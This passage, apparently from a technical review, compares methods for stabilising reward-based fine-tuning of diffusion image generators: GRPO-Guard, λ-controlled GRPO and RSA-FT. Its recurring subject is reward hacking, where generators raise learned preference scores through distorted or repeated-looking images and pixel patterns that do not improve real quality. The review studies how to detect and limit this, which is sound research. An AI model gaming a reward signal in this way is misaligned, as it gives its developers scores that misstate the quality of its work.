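The training rewards were almost equal in every pair, so GRPO-Guard did not protect quality merely by making the model learn less. On Stable Diffusion, it prevented nearly all of the measured damage for text rendering but only about a third for GenEval.

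These quality scores can be misleading. In the PickScore run, Flow-GRPO raised their average to 1.16, but the sample images show distorted bodies and nearly identical faces from different random seeds. All three scores come from learned models of preference or quality, which evidently did not detect these defects. People also compared 100 pairs of images from the GenEval and text-rendering runs, and clearly favoured GRPO-Guard for image quality and overall.

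GRPO-Guard used a learning rate of 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion, a third of Flow-GRPO's, so smaller updates may account for some of its benefit. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because GRPO-Guard also rescales the gradients. In the ablation, correcting only the negative shift considerably reduced the loss of quality, which supports the main explanation.

GRPO-Guard can also work alongside a KL penalty. In the supplement's text-rendering curves, a penalty of 0.04 slowed Flow-GRPO substantially, while GRPO-Guard with the same penalty learned faster and kept a higher quality score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even when clipping works properly, it can't remove hacking caused by the reward model itself. If the reward model scores vivid colours too highly, clipping only makes the generator move towards them in smaller steps.

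### Instability that comes from the sampler

Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, trace the problems with the ratio to one number for each denoising step, which they call the *path variance*:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}.$$

The quantity $\lambda_t$ measures how far the update moved the predicted mean relative to the noise the sampler adds at that step. The log ratio is Gaussian with mean $-\lambda_t/2$ and variance $\lambda_t$.

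Suppose an update moves the mean by 0.02. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, $\lambda_t$ is 0.04 and the median ratio is 0.98. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, as it might near the end of generation, the same update gives a $\lambda_t$ of 1 and a median ratio of 0.61, much further from 1.

In this theory, the ratio averages exactly 1 because a few large values balance the many small ones. In the GRPO-Guard experiments, the average was below 1. The difference arises because practical implementations average the log probability over all the values in an image instead of summing it, which shrinks the random spread far more than the negative shift. In a small test version of Stable Diffusion 3, the log ratio at the last step averaged −0.0027 with a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so hardly any ratio could have exceeded 1.

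λ-controlled GRPO calculates the expected mean and spread of the log ratio at each step and uses them to correct it. It also sets a budget $\tau$ for the path variance and multiplies the update at step $t$ by

$$\min\left(1, \sqrt{\tau/\lambda_t}\right).$$

A step at four times its budget gets half the normal update, and a step within its budget gets the full one.

The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with either their λ control or GRPO-Guard's ratio normalisation, keeping the reward and training pipeline the same. With GRPO-Guard's normalisation, the average PickScore on validation prompts fell from 0.833 at step 40 to 0.813 at step 80, while the path variance in the late steps rose to about 3.4 times the budget. With λ control, the path variance stayed near the budget and PickScore rose throughout. On 762 new prompts, the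 best checkpoint scored 0.836 with λ control and 0.828 with GRPO-Guard's normalisation.

The reward is therefore not necessarily the cause of an unstable run. Both runs used PickScore, an ordinary overall reward, and only the run with the older update rule deteriorated. The reward still has some influence, because it determines the advantages, which affect how far each update moves the mean. A noisy detailed reward could make the same problem worse. However, the theory doesn't explain the oscillation in the FinPercep-RM runs, because they used ReFL, which has no probability ratios.

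Results on other tasks were weaker. λ control improved text rendering on Stable Diffusion from 0.563 to 0.583 on new prompts, but on the validation prompts the older normalisation scored slightly higher, at 0.574 against 0.566. The late steps used only about 3% of their budget in that run, so the budget probably contributed little to the improvement. On FLUX.1-dev, λ control tied with plain Flow-GRPO on PickScore, and all methods were about equal on GenEval. The Stable Diffusion runs used a single GPU and small groups, and the FLUX runs used one random seed.

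λ control does not prevent slow drift either. For Gaussian steps, $\lambda_t/2$ is exactly the KL divergence between the updated policy and the one that generated the images. The budget therefore limits each update, but not the total distance from the original generator. Many small, stable updates can still lead to reward hacking, and the main comparisons mostly measure the training reward, so they can't show whether this happened.

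### Reward gradients that exploit small changes

Methods such as ReFL and DRaFT follow the reward model's gradient and do not use probability ratios, so they need other limits. The gradient can point towards tiny changes that raise the score without improving the picture, like the regular patterns a super-resolution network learned when trained on MUSIQ.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, look for such changes by measuring the *sharpness* of the reward, which is how far the score can fall after a small change to the image:

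$$S = r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $\rho$ is its maximum size. If two images both score 0.30, but the worst small change lowers one score to 0.29 and the other to 0.22, the second score is much sharper and probably less trustworthy.

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked the reward's sharpness over the run. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so these scores tended to be lower when the reward was sharper. The correlations don't establish that sharpness lowered the scores. Sharpness and the scores could both change during training for another reason, such as the generator moving away from the images that HPSv2 learned from.

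Their method, RSA-FT, trains the generator on a pessimistic version of the reward and leaves the reward model unchanged. Each training step works roughly like this:

1. The generator makes an image, and the method computes the gradient of its reward.
2. It shifts the image slightly in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.
3. It shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.
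4. It computes the gradient again with both shifts in place and uses the result to update the original weights.

A gain now has to survive small changes to both the image and the generator. A score that depends on a precise pixel pattern should lose much of its advantage, but a preference for vivid colours would probably survive, because a small change leaves the colours vivid.

The table shows training on the HPS reward, with scores on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark:

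| Generator and method | HPS (the reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| With DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| With DRaFT and RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, before training | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| With ReFL | 31.22 | 22.37 | 1.151 |
| With ReFL and RSA-FT | 31.43 | 22.41 | 1.168 |

RSA-FT raised the training reward and the other two scores together, whereas in reward hacking the other scores usually fall as the training reward rises. The gains on Stable Diffusion 3 were small, and PickScore only returned to about its original level. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, shifting just the image or just the weights also helped DRaFT, but shifting both gave the best scores.

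Kim and Sim measured how far training moved the generator by computing the FID between images from the original and trained generators. Adding RSA-FT reduced the FID from 76 to 49 with ReFL but raised it slightly, from 89 to 93, with DRTune, another gradient method, so RSA-FT doesn't simply keep the generator close to where it started. The paper also gives two different ImageReward scores for DRTune with RSA-FT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 1.452 in one table and 0.903 in the text and another table.

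Seventeen people also compared images made with and without RSA-FT. Kim and Sim treat the participants' preferences only as supporting evidence, because the study was too small for definite conclusions.
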